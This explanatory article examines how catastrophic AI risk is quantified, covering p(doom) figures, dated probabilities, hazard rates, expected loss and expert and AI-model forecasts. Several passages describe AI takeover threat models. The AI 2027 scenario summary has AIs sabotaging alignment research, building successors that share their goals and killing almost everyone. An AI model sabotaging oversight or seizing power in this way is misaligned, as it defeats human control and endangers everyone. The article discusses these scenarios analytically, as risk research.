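# Measuring catastrophic AI risk: probabilities by a fixed date and expected-loss measures

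## What a number for catastrophic AI risk measures

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a global disaster, up to human extinction. People who warn of it often state their view as a single percentage, informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, in the Canadian newspaper L'Express, the term probably originated with a Boston programmer in 2009, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made it popular. A p(doom) is usually someone's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad, often given without a date or a definition. Economists more often use an expected loss, which weights each possible outcome by its probability and size. The two measures can rank the same dangers in opposite orders.

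### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could come in the next few years, but gave no percentage.

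Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and reporters looked for other people's estimates. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, listed Hubinger's figure alongside those of Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Amodei's figure came from a conference a year earlier, which Axios covered in *Amodei on AI* (2025). CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* and the Irish Examiner's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* had reported Hinton's range with different meanings.

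| Person | Figure | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Axios |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI takes control from humans | "eventually" | CBS News |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | human extinction | three decades | Irish Examiner |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Musk | up to 20% | undefined "risk" | none | Axios |

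Suppose Hinton puts both of his figures at 15%. Then either an AI takeover would almost always lead to extinction within thirty years, or AI could kill everyone without taking over. He may not have meant to imply either. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he says anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### Event, period, policy and person

A usable figure needs a defined event. Extinction means that no human is left alive. Takeover means that AI systems hold power over the world's affairs and humans cannot get it back, though people may live on under it. A lesser catastrophe is an event that passes a stated threshold of harm, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, but that most people survive. Every extinction also passes the one-tenth threshold, so the probability of extinction cannot be higher than the probability that at least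 a tenth of humanity dies over the same period. Extinction and takeover can each happen without the other. Terrorists might kill everyone with an AI-designed virus without AI taking power, and a takeover might leave billions alive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, distinguished the two when he joined the September debate. He warned of an "irreversible loss of control" and then added that "most people could die", as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

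The choice of event can reverse a person's answer. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that the chances of AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, deserve debate. He credited Hubinger with at least naming the event. It is much harder to tell which event Amodei's 25% covers. He paired it with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", which leaves no probability for a future that is merely poor. The online essay *varieties of doom* separates seven outcomes that people call doom, beginning with a world in which machines satisfy every human desire better than other humans can. Its writer used to say 12% in private conversation and found that the number matched no specific belief.

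Reports can misstate the period even when the speaker has stated it. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later changed the claim to extinction "by 2030". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in the article. The Los Angeles Times' headline and L'Express also dropped "more than" from Hubinger's estimate, which was a lower bound that 11% and 60% would both satisfy.

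Assumptions about policy are harder to see, because speakers seldom state them. Senator Bernie Sanders had by then introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until a regulator sets safety rules. A forecaster who expects such laws to pass will give a lower figure than one who expects them to fail, even if the two agree about the technology. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that some optimists surely expect governments to ban or curb AI, so their low numbers are no argument against regulation. Suppose someone puts extinction at 20% if governments leave AI alone and at 2% if they restrict it tightly, and thinks the two courses equally likely. That person can truthfully answer 20%, 2% or 11%. The all-things-considered forecast is 11%, but a campaigner for restrictions would more naturally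 quote 20%.

It also matters whose probability a figure represents. Hubinger presented the figure as a personal view ("I personally think"), and the Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, noted that Anthropic had not adopted it. L'Express attributed it to Coxon, who had described what AI developers believe without giving a percentage. The median that a survey or forecasting panel publishes may not be any one participant's view.

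### Degree of belief and expectation

The probability a person gives for an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, a measure of how confident they are that it will happen.

- The urn holds 10 red balls and 90 white ones, and someone draws a ball blind.
- A person who gives AI extinction a 10% chance is as confident of it as of drawing red.

People can hold such a belief about an event no one has seen before, and critics of Hubinger's post objected to this. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a century of aviation records. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argued that people outside the field hear "10%" from an Anthropic researcher and assume it is an expert estimate backed by data, but that such figures come mostly from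 prior assumptions and judgment.

They are right that Hubinger has no record of past AI extinctions to count, so his 10% is worth only as much as the evidence and judgment behind it. But the number is still informative, because someone who says 10% and someone who says 0.1% disagree about the world, and each can name developments that would change their mind. Gold grants that probabilities help people compare beliefs and update them. The problem he describes is mostly that the public hears the number differently from people inside an AI company, where it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Axios likened the warning, as the public hears it, to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

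An expectation is a weighted average. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results.

- A ticket pays £500 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise.
- Its expected value is 0.01 × £500 + 0.99 × £0 = £5.

The £5 is the average payout per ticket for someone who holds a great many such tickets, though no single ticket pays that amount. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applied the same calculation to human lives. He wrote that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, which is one thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion. This is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by one thousandth of itself would save about 800,000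 expected lives. In the event, either everyone dies or nobody does, and people disagree about whether an average is the right guide to such a gamble.

### Hazard rate and cumulative probability

Fixed-date probabilities are easier to compare when split into a rate and a length of time. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The fixed-date probability, F(T), is the chance that it happens by time T.

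When the hazard is constant, one follows from the other. Divide the period T into short steps of length Δ. The chance of getting safely through one step is about 1 − hΔ, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hΔ) multiplied by itself T/Δ times. As the steps shrink, that product approaches exp(−hT). The probability that the catastrophe has happened by time T is the remainder:

F(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

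With a hazard of 0.5% a year, h is 0.005, and

F(10) = 1 − exp(−0.05) ≈ 4.9%

F(50) = 1 − exp(−0.25) ≈ 22%

Adding the yearly rates would give 5% and 25%. The totals are lower because each year's 0.5% applies only if humanity has survived until then. The difference is trivial over ten years and grows with time.

Rearranging the formula as h = −ln(1 − F)/T shows how much confusing two dates changes a risk estimate. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 1.05% a year, which gives a chance of about 4.4% from September 2026 to the end of 2030. If the chance by the end of 2030 were 10% instead, the same hazard continued to September 2036 would bring the total to about 22%. Shendruk's "by 2030" therefore implies more than twice the risk that Hubinger described over the same period.

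This conversion assumes a constant hazard, which Hubinger probably does not expect. He said after his post that the risk from today's models is low, so he is worried about systems that do not exist yet. If the hazard starts near zero and climbs throughout the decade, his 10% leaves less than 4.4% for the years to 2030 and more for the years after.

Someone who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe with no date, and means it for all time, must believe that the hazard will eventually fall to almost nothing, perhaps because people learn to control the technology. If the hazard stayed constant at any level above zero, the probability of catastrophe by time T, F(T), would approach 100% as T grows.

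### A probability by a date, or a weighted loss

Three invented risk profiles show how much a single percentage can leave out. Profile 1 is a 10% chance of human extinction at year 5 and no risk afterwards. Profile 2 is a constant extinction hazard of 0.5% a year. Profile 3 is a 30% chance, at year 5, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

Over ten years, the probability of the named event is 10% in Profile 1, 4.9% in Profile 2 and 30% in Profile 3, even though Profile 3 is the only one in which humanity is certain to survive. Over fifty years, the probability is higher in Profile 2 than in Profile 1, although the dangers are the same and only the end date has changed.

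An older measure of risk includes the size of the loss. The blogger Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, answered the Anthropic researchers with the formula R = H × E × V, where H ("hazard") is the probability of a harmful event, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. His H is a plain probability, not a yearly rate. He noted that for extinction, the exposure is at most all the human life that would otherwise have been lived until the sun burns out. People using F(T) can avoid deciding whether to count all of that life and how much weight to give it.

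Risk can be reported either as F(T), the probability of a defined catastrophe by a stated date, or as a loss weighted by its size, its timing and people's attitude to very large losses. The better measure may depend on whether one is forecasting, communicating or deciding.

F(T) appeals to forecasters because it specifies an event and a date, so two of them can at least tell that they disagree. In the Financial Times on 23 September 2026, the columnist Tim Harford recalled the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, which is to tie the forecast to something objective, set a deadline and wait. Harford conceded that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. Someone addressing the public needs a figure that listeners will understand as intended, and events in September 2026 suggested that this is difficult.

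Good decisions require more than an accurate forecast. Harford retells the case of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have saved them. In a similar example from the essay *varieties of doom*, someone in 1900 who gives the greenhouse effect a 20% chance of causing doom might still reject a ban on industrial machinery. To decide whether a ban was worthwhile, they would also have to know how bad the warming would be, how soon it would come and what the ban would cost.

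## The probability of catastrophe by a given date

Let τ be the time, in years from now, at which a defined catastrophe happens, and let it be infinite if the catastrophe never happens. The fixed-date probability is

F(T) = P(τ ≤ T)

F(T) never decreases as T gets later, because a catastrophe that has happened by year 10 has also happened by year 20. As T grows without limit, F(T) approaches the probability that the catastrophe ever happens, which is what an undated p(doom) means if taken literally.

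The probability of catastrophe by a fixed date, such as the end of 2036, falls as the date approaches, even if the yearly risk stays constant, because less time remains. The probability over "the next ten years" does not fall in this way, because the window moves with the calendar. With a constant extinction hazard of 0.5% a year, the chance of extinction by year 10 is 4.9% today, but 2.5% for people still alive at year 5. A forecaster can therefore halve their estimate for a fixed date without becoming more optimistic about the technology.

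### The case for a dated probability

A dated probability makes disagreements easy to spot, and even a loosely defined probability can help. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the practice of asking employees of AI companies for their p(doom). If someone answers 80%, the conversation can go straight to what a person in that job should do. If the answer is below 1%, the writer assumes that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments and starts with them. That assumption is too quick, since a person can know the arguments and reject them, but the answer still shows where the conversation needs to begin.

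Dated forecasts of milder events can also be scored. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score means the forecast was closer to the outcome.

- Ana says there is a 30% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out a large city by a certain date. Ben says 10%.
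- If it happens, Ana scores 0.49 and Ben 0.81. If it does not, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben 0.01.

A forecaster's score on one question is weak evidence of accuracy, but over many questions forecasters can expect their best average score if they report the probabilities they believe. If the true probability is p, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

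Nobody can meaningfully score forecasts of extinction against the outcome, because people can do the scoring only if extinction hasn't happened, and then the lowest forecast always scores best. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful calculation, pointed out that the incentives are also unusual. People who bet on sports or markets lose money when they are overconfident, whereas people who warn of extinction are asking for resources now and don't expect to be alive if they are right.

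A third use is to compare a risk with the highest level society will tolerate. In the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, another LessWrong post, one participant suggested keeping AI's risk to humanity no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Such comparisons require both figures to cover the same period. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of public estimates, shows industrial safety limits on the same axis as p(doom), with a warning that the limits apply per year or per event while p(doom) is a one-time probability for civilisation. If a regulator tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, that comes to about 0.1% over ten years, so a ten-year extinction risk of 4.9% is roughly fifty times the tolerated level.

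People can agree on F(T), the probability of catastrophe by date T, without agreeing on ethics. Someone who cares only about people alive today and someone who counts every future generation may both put the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10%, even if they disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

### The same risks at different horizons

The three invented profiles show how much the probability of catastrophe depends on the choice of date and threshold. In Profile 1 all the extinction risk falls at year 5, in Profile 2 the extinction hazard is constant, and in Profile 3 a tenth of humanity may die at year 5.

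| Horizon | Profile 1: extinction | Profile 2: extinction | Profile 3: extinction | Profile 3: at least a tenth of humanity dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 10% | 4.9% | 0% | 30% |
| 21 years | 10% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 50 years | 10% | 22% | 0% | 30% |
| 100 years | 10% | 39% | 0% | 30% |

At year 10, Profile 1 looks twice as bad as Profile 2. To find where the order flips, set the two equal:

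1 − exp(−0.005T) = 0.10

T = −ln(0.9)/0.005 ≈ 21 years

By year 50, Profile 2 is more than twice as bad as Profile 1. The ranking also reverses over a four-year window, where Profile 1 scores zero because its only dangerous moment comes just after the window ends.

Both profiles stay the same from one row of the table to the next, so a campaigner could play down either one by choosing the date. Publishing F(T) for several dates makes this harder. It also shows how the risk accumulates over time, with a single jump in Profile 1 and a steady climb in Profile 2 for as long as anyone is alive.

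The threshold matters as much as the date. If the event is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, Profile 3 scores 30% at year 10, three times Profile 1's score. If the threshold is half of humanity, Profile 3 scores zero, while the scores of the other two profiles don't change.

### What one figure leaves out

F(10) is the same whether the catastrophe comes next month or in the last week of year 10. Moving Profile 1's extinction from year 5 to year 9 would give everyone four more years of life, but its ten-year score would still be 10%.

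This measure ignores what happens after the cut-off date, which can badly distort the assessment of a policy that delays catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction at year 9, and a policy's only effect is to postpone it to year 11. The policy gives humanity two more years if the catastrophe comes, but F(10) falls from 10% to zero, as if the danger had been removed, and F(20) stays at 10%, showing no benefit. A different policy that postponed extinction from year 1 to year 9 would give eight more years and leave F(10) unchanged, so a government that judged policies by F(10) would prefer the less valuable delay.

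*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Suppose that superintelligence would have a 50% chance of causing extinction soon after it arrived in 2030. The plan would then reduce the chance of extinction by 2035 from 50% to zero, even if nobody used the extra decade to make AI safer. The chance of extinction by 2050 would fall only if the risk on arrival fell. If the decade's safety research cut that risk to 15%, the 2050 figure would drop from 50% to 15%. The later date is clearly better for judging the research, but it leaves out the value of the ten extra years. One alternative to a cut-off is a discount rate, which gradually reduces the weight of later harms.

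The probability also doesn't reflect how far a catastrophe exceeds the threshold. If a catastrophe is defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, an event that kills 800 million people counts the same as one that kills all eight billion, while an event that kills 700 million doesn't count.

A single forecast also averages over different policies. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the chance of an AI takeover under five levels of effort to prevent it. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and the risk is 7%. Under Plan C, in the middle, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months over its rivals. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the risk is 75%. The gap between 7% and 75% probably overstates what adopting Plan A would achieve by itself, because some of it may reflect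 the kind of world in which countries would agree to the plan.

### The point of no return

A dated forecast of extinction refers to the day people die, but the last day they could have prevented it may be years earlier. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo calls that earlier date the point of no return, and defines it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues in much the same way that the time when people can still act is what matters for extinction, the collapse of civilisation and climate change.

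According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the point of no return will probably come well before any visible attack. It could be the day a dangerous system is deployed, the day its training ends, or years before either. Kokotajlo describes three ways it could come before AI has any political power. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI locked in a secure computer, nobody knows how to align it, and rivals are about to build and release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made politics so tribal that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

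The AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, AI 2027, sets out a possible catastrophe year by year. Its co-author Eli Lifland described the plot in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. In the worse of the two endings, a committee of officials and company staff votes in 2027 to continue AI development despite signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research. The AIs then design successors that share their goals. In 2028 they build robots that build more robots, and the United States and China sign a deal that relies on misaligned AIs from both sides. By 2030 humans may still formally approve decisions but have little power, and the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland said the AIs don't rush because they first want to be sure they can survive without people.

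Someone living in that story in early 2029 could correctly put the chance of extinction by the end of the year at zero, even though by then it would probably be too late to change how the story ends.

If the point of no return always comes L years before the catastrophe, the probability of having passed it by time T is F(T + L), compared with F(T) for the catastrophe itself. If Profile 1 has a lag of three years, the last chance to prevent extinction is at year 2, and there is a 10% chance that people miss it. The outcome is settled at year 3, but the chance of extinction by year 4 is still zero. Conservation biologists have a related idea, extinction debt, for species that are bound to die out although some members are still alive.

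The earlier date is plainly the one to use for planning, but it is much harder to forecast in a way that anyone can check. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. In November 2026 Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months (reported in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). One reader asked what would follow if humanity had already lost control three months earlier. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people speak of losing control as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something milder. Mowshowitz recommends separate forecasts for the point of no return, a visible takeover and everyone's death, which at least keeps people from mistaking one for another.

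### Objections to p(doom)

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, Isaac King (2024) argued that people worried about AI should drop the term, mainly because he found it ambiguous. It can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or the chance of death soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills us. These probabilities can differ enormously, and so can the disagreements behind them, which may be about whether language models can become AGI at all or about how hard it is to align a superintelligence.

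King's other objections were about persuasion. He argued that opponents dismiss the number as made up, and the argument then shifts from AI to the nature of probability. Campaigners had alarmed the world about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids while mostly keeping numerical probabilities in academic settings. He also thought p(doom) had become a sign of membership in a subculture, which made the group easy to mock. With a general audience, he would say "It's risky" without giving a number.

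Vladimir Nesov's reply gave the ambiguity a sharper example.

- Alice's p(doom) is 90%. She means that humanity will probably lose power over its future, and she isn't especially worried that AI will kill everyone.
- Bob expects exactly the same, but takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies. He says 5%.

They appear to disagree by 85 percentage points but hold the same view of the future. Part of the confusion comes from the technical term "existential catastrophe", which many people treat as a synonym for doom. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can include permanent loss of power as well as extinction. Paul Christiano, replying to the same post, recommended talking directly about extinction, AI takeover or whatever outcome the speaker has in mind.

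The advice on persuasion met more resistance. The commenter quetzal_rainbow predicted that people would respond to "It's risky" by saying that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, and saw no way to answer them without probabilities. King replied that in that case the other side would have raised the subject first. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where King posted the same essay, another reader recalled that many people had dismissed earlier arguments about the far future as mathematical blackmail because they rested on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. According to this reader, the public began to listen once campaigners stressed that the probability was not tiny. King agreed but thought that "bad things are likely" would reach an ordinary person better than "bad things are 50% likely". None of the three had data on which wording works.

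Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom L'Express credited with popularising the term, says that other people invented it, and he wants them to stop using it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his five objections:

1. A useful probability depends on what people do about the danger.
2. People with the same number may have wildly different pictures of what will happen.
3. The intuitions behind the number are rough, and forcing them into a figure may damage a person's thinking.
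4. Most people have never had the basic training in calibration that they would need to state such a number meaningfully.
5. In practice the number works as a social label, like a star sign.

His third objection mentions "log-odds", the logarithm of the odds for and against. On that scale a tenfold error in the odds is easy to make, and it can change the probability a lot. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times lower, 1 to 90, give 1.1%, and odds ten times higher, 10 to 9, give 53%. King had used nearly the same range, about 1% to 50%, in an exchange with a reader who concluded that the estimates were uninformative. That conclusion seems too harsh, because a range of 1% to 53%, though very wide, rules out both the view that the danger is negligible and the view that it is certain.

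Instead of p(doom), Yudkowsky would ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Commenters on LessWrong objected to this question too. One asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty, a US regulation and a decision by a few laboratories are very different. Another said that no policy simply prevents extinction, and asked whether it had to lower the probability to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. A third found this pedantic, because the useful answer to someone who asks how to mend a door is to replace the hinge, without estimating the chance that the new hinge will work. But people know a great deal about doors, whereas, as another commenter observed, nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for the next fifty years.

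The same commenter who asked for a percentage called "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a perfectly reasonable question, and thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk without giving an overall estimate. Asking for that estimate along with a few of the assumptions behind it would easily satisfy both sides. Naming the event and the date removes most of the ambiguity King raised, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's first two objections, because two people can agree on a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 for unrelated reasons and expect opposite results from the same law.

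### Splitting the forecast by when AI arrives

One way to expose some of those reasons is to forecast separately when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be if it arrives then. Before 2025 an AI forecaster whose overall estimate of existential catastrophe was about 50% published this breakdown:

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Chance of catastrophe if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
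| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

Each contribution is the product of the two percentages before it. The total matches the forecaster's original guess, so the two ways of estimating the risk were at least consistent.

A catastrophe caused by AGI cannot happen before AGI exists, so the chance of one by 2030 is at most the sum of the first two contributions in the table, about 5.5%. The chance would be lower if some catastrophes came years after AGI arrived. A person with these beliefs could answer "about 50%" to a question with no date and "at most 5.5%" to a question about 2030.

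Forecast arrival dates have since moved much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Suppose someone accepts the old estimates of danger but now puts 80% on AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030, 15% on the 2030s, 4% on 2040 to 2060 and 1% on later. The overall risk rises only from 50% to 59%, but the ceiling for 2030 rises from 5.5% to 48%. Only the expected arrival date has changed, but a reader who compared just the two figures for 2030 might conclude that this person now thought AI far more dangerous.

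The reverse case is also common. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum described people who think that language models will never become AGI but that real AGI would be hard to align. Such people may give a high probability of doom by 2100 and a low one by 2030. Another reader doubted that splitting the number makes it more reliable, because neither half has a track record. That is a fair criticism of the estimates' accuracy, but two people can still use the split to see which half they disagree about.

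The forecaster's risk estimate in the third column falls from 65% to 45% as AGI arrives later, partly because safety researchers would have more time. The drop does not measure the effect of delay, since AGI might also come late because governments had learned to cooperate, and a delay forced on unwilling companies would not necessarily bring that cooperation. The forecaster was unsure whether more time would help coordination at all, since the leaders of a later race might care less about safety.

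The table also leaves out policy, which was Yudkowsky's first objection. Combining Greenblatt's five plans with the five arrival periods would require 25 conditional probabilities of catastrophe, and few people have thought carefully about any of them.

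## Where fixed-date estimates for AI come from and how reliable they are

Forecasters have answered simpler conditional questions. The best-documented answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events more accurately. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

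### The 2026 expert panel

In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

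The experts' medians for the two scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Their medians without a scenario, and the AI models' forecasts in the last row, come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
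| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute describes the rapid scenario as roughly five times as dangerous as the slow one. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve to one. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's view that AI may well beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 should give more weight to the rapid-scenario row than to the row without a scenario.

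The definition leaves out some outcomes that people call doom. A bloodless AI takeover wouldn't count, and neither would a disaster that killed 1% of humanity every year for thirty years, because deaths wouldn't reach 10% in any five-year period.

The panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial on their own.

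The experts' median estimates without a scenario imply a yearly hazard of about 0.07% until the end of 2030, 0.09% from then until 2050 and 0.06% for the rest of the century. These rates are nearly constant, which is odd if the danger comes mostly from systems that do not exist yet. This may be an artifact of using medians, since the median estimates for 2030 and 2100 may come from different experts.

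### AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models, on 11 September 2026. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads what it finds and submits new probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

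The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Harford (2026) put the 2050 figure at less than 5% in *The problem with P(doom)*. He wrote a couple of weeks after the launch, so the weekly forecasts may have changed by then.

The AI forecasts imply an annual hazard that rises and then falls. It is about 0.11% until the end of 2030, 0.29% from then until 2050 and 0.14% after that. For the first twelve months, the models gave a probability of only 0.01%. Their forecasts were higher when they assumed faster progress. Each model predicted the best AI system's score on an index of capabilities in March 2027, then assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction. This made the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 1.42 times as high.

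The Forecasting Research Institute defends the use of AI forecasters by citing a July 2026 result in which a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. That is good evidence of skill on questions that have already resolved, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050. The models' forecasts also may not be independent of human ones, because a model that searches the web can find the expert panel's medians and many quoted p(doom)s.

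Some estimates are misquoted. In its launch post, the institute says Dario Amodei put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, but he did not mention extinction or give a date.

### Earlier tournaments and surveys

The institute's first large study of such risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Hadshar, who wrote an account of it with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part from June to October. They worked through four stages and tried to change one another's minds. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

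| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the figures for the wider catastrophe, rounding the superforecasters' to 2%.

If the medians are a fair guide, the experts thought about a quarter of these catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters thought a little under a fifth would. The two groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe at all. Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

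The experts on the 2026 panel put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, while the tournament's experts had put nearly the same catastrophe at 12%. The two groups were made up of different people, so the lower estimate doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Many of their differences came from general worldviews that had little to do with AI.

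There is some evidence that the tournament's experts understood AI better than its superforecasters. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to a set of advances in AI that later happened, while experts had given 24.6%. But this comparison includes only advances that happened, so someone who answered 100% to every question would have beaten both groups.

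The research group AI Impacts has surveyed much larger numbers of AI researchers. It asks them to assume that AI able to outperform humans at every task will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The Manifold prediction market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* quotes the worst option as "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers aren't fixed-date probabilities because the question has no date. They are also conditional on the technology arriving, and extinction is only an example of the event.

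In the first of these surveys, published in 2017, the median probability given to the worst option was 5%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave it at least 10%. Campaigners often quote the 38%, but it also means that most respondents gave less than 10%. Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%, and a quarter put it above 25%.

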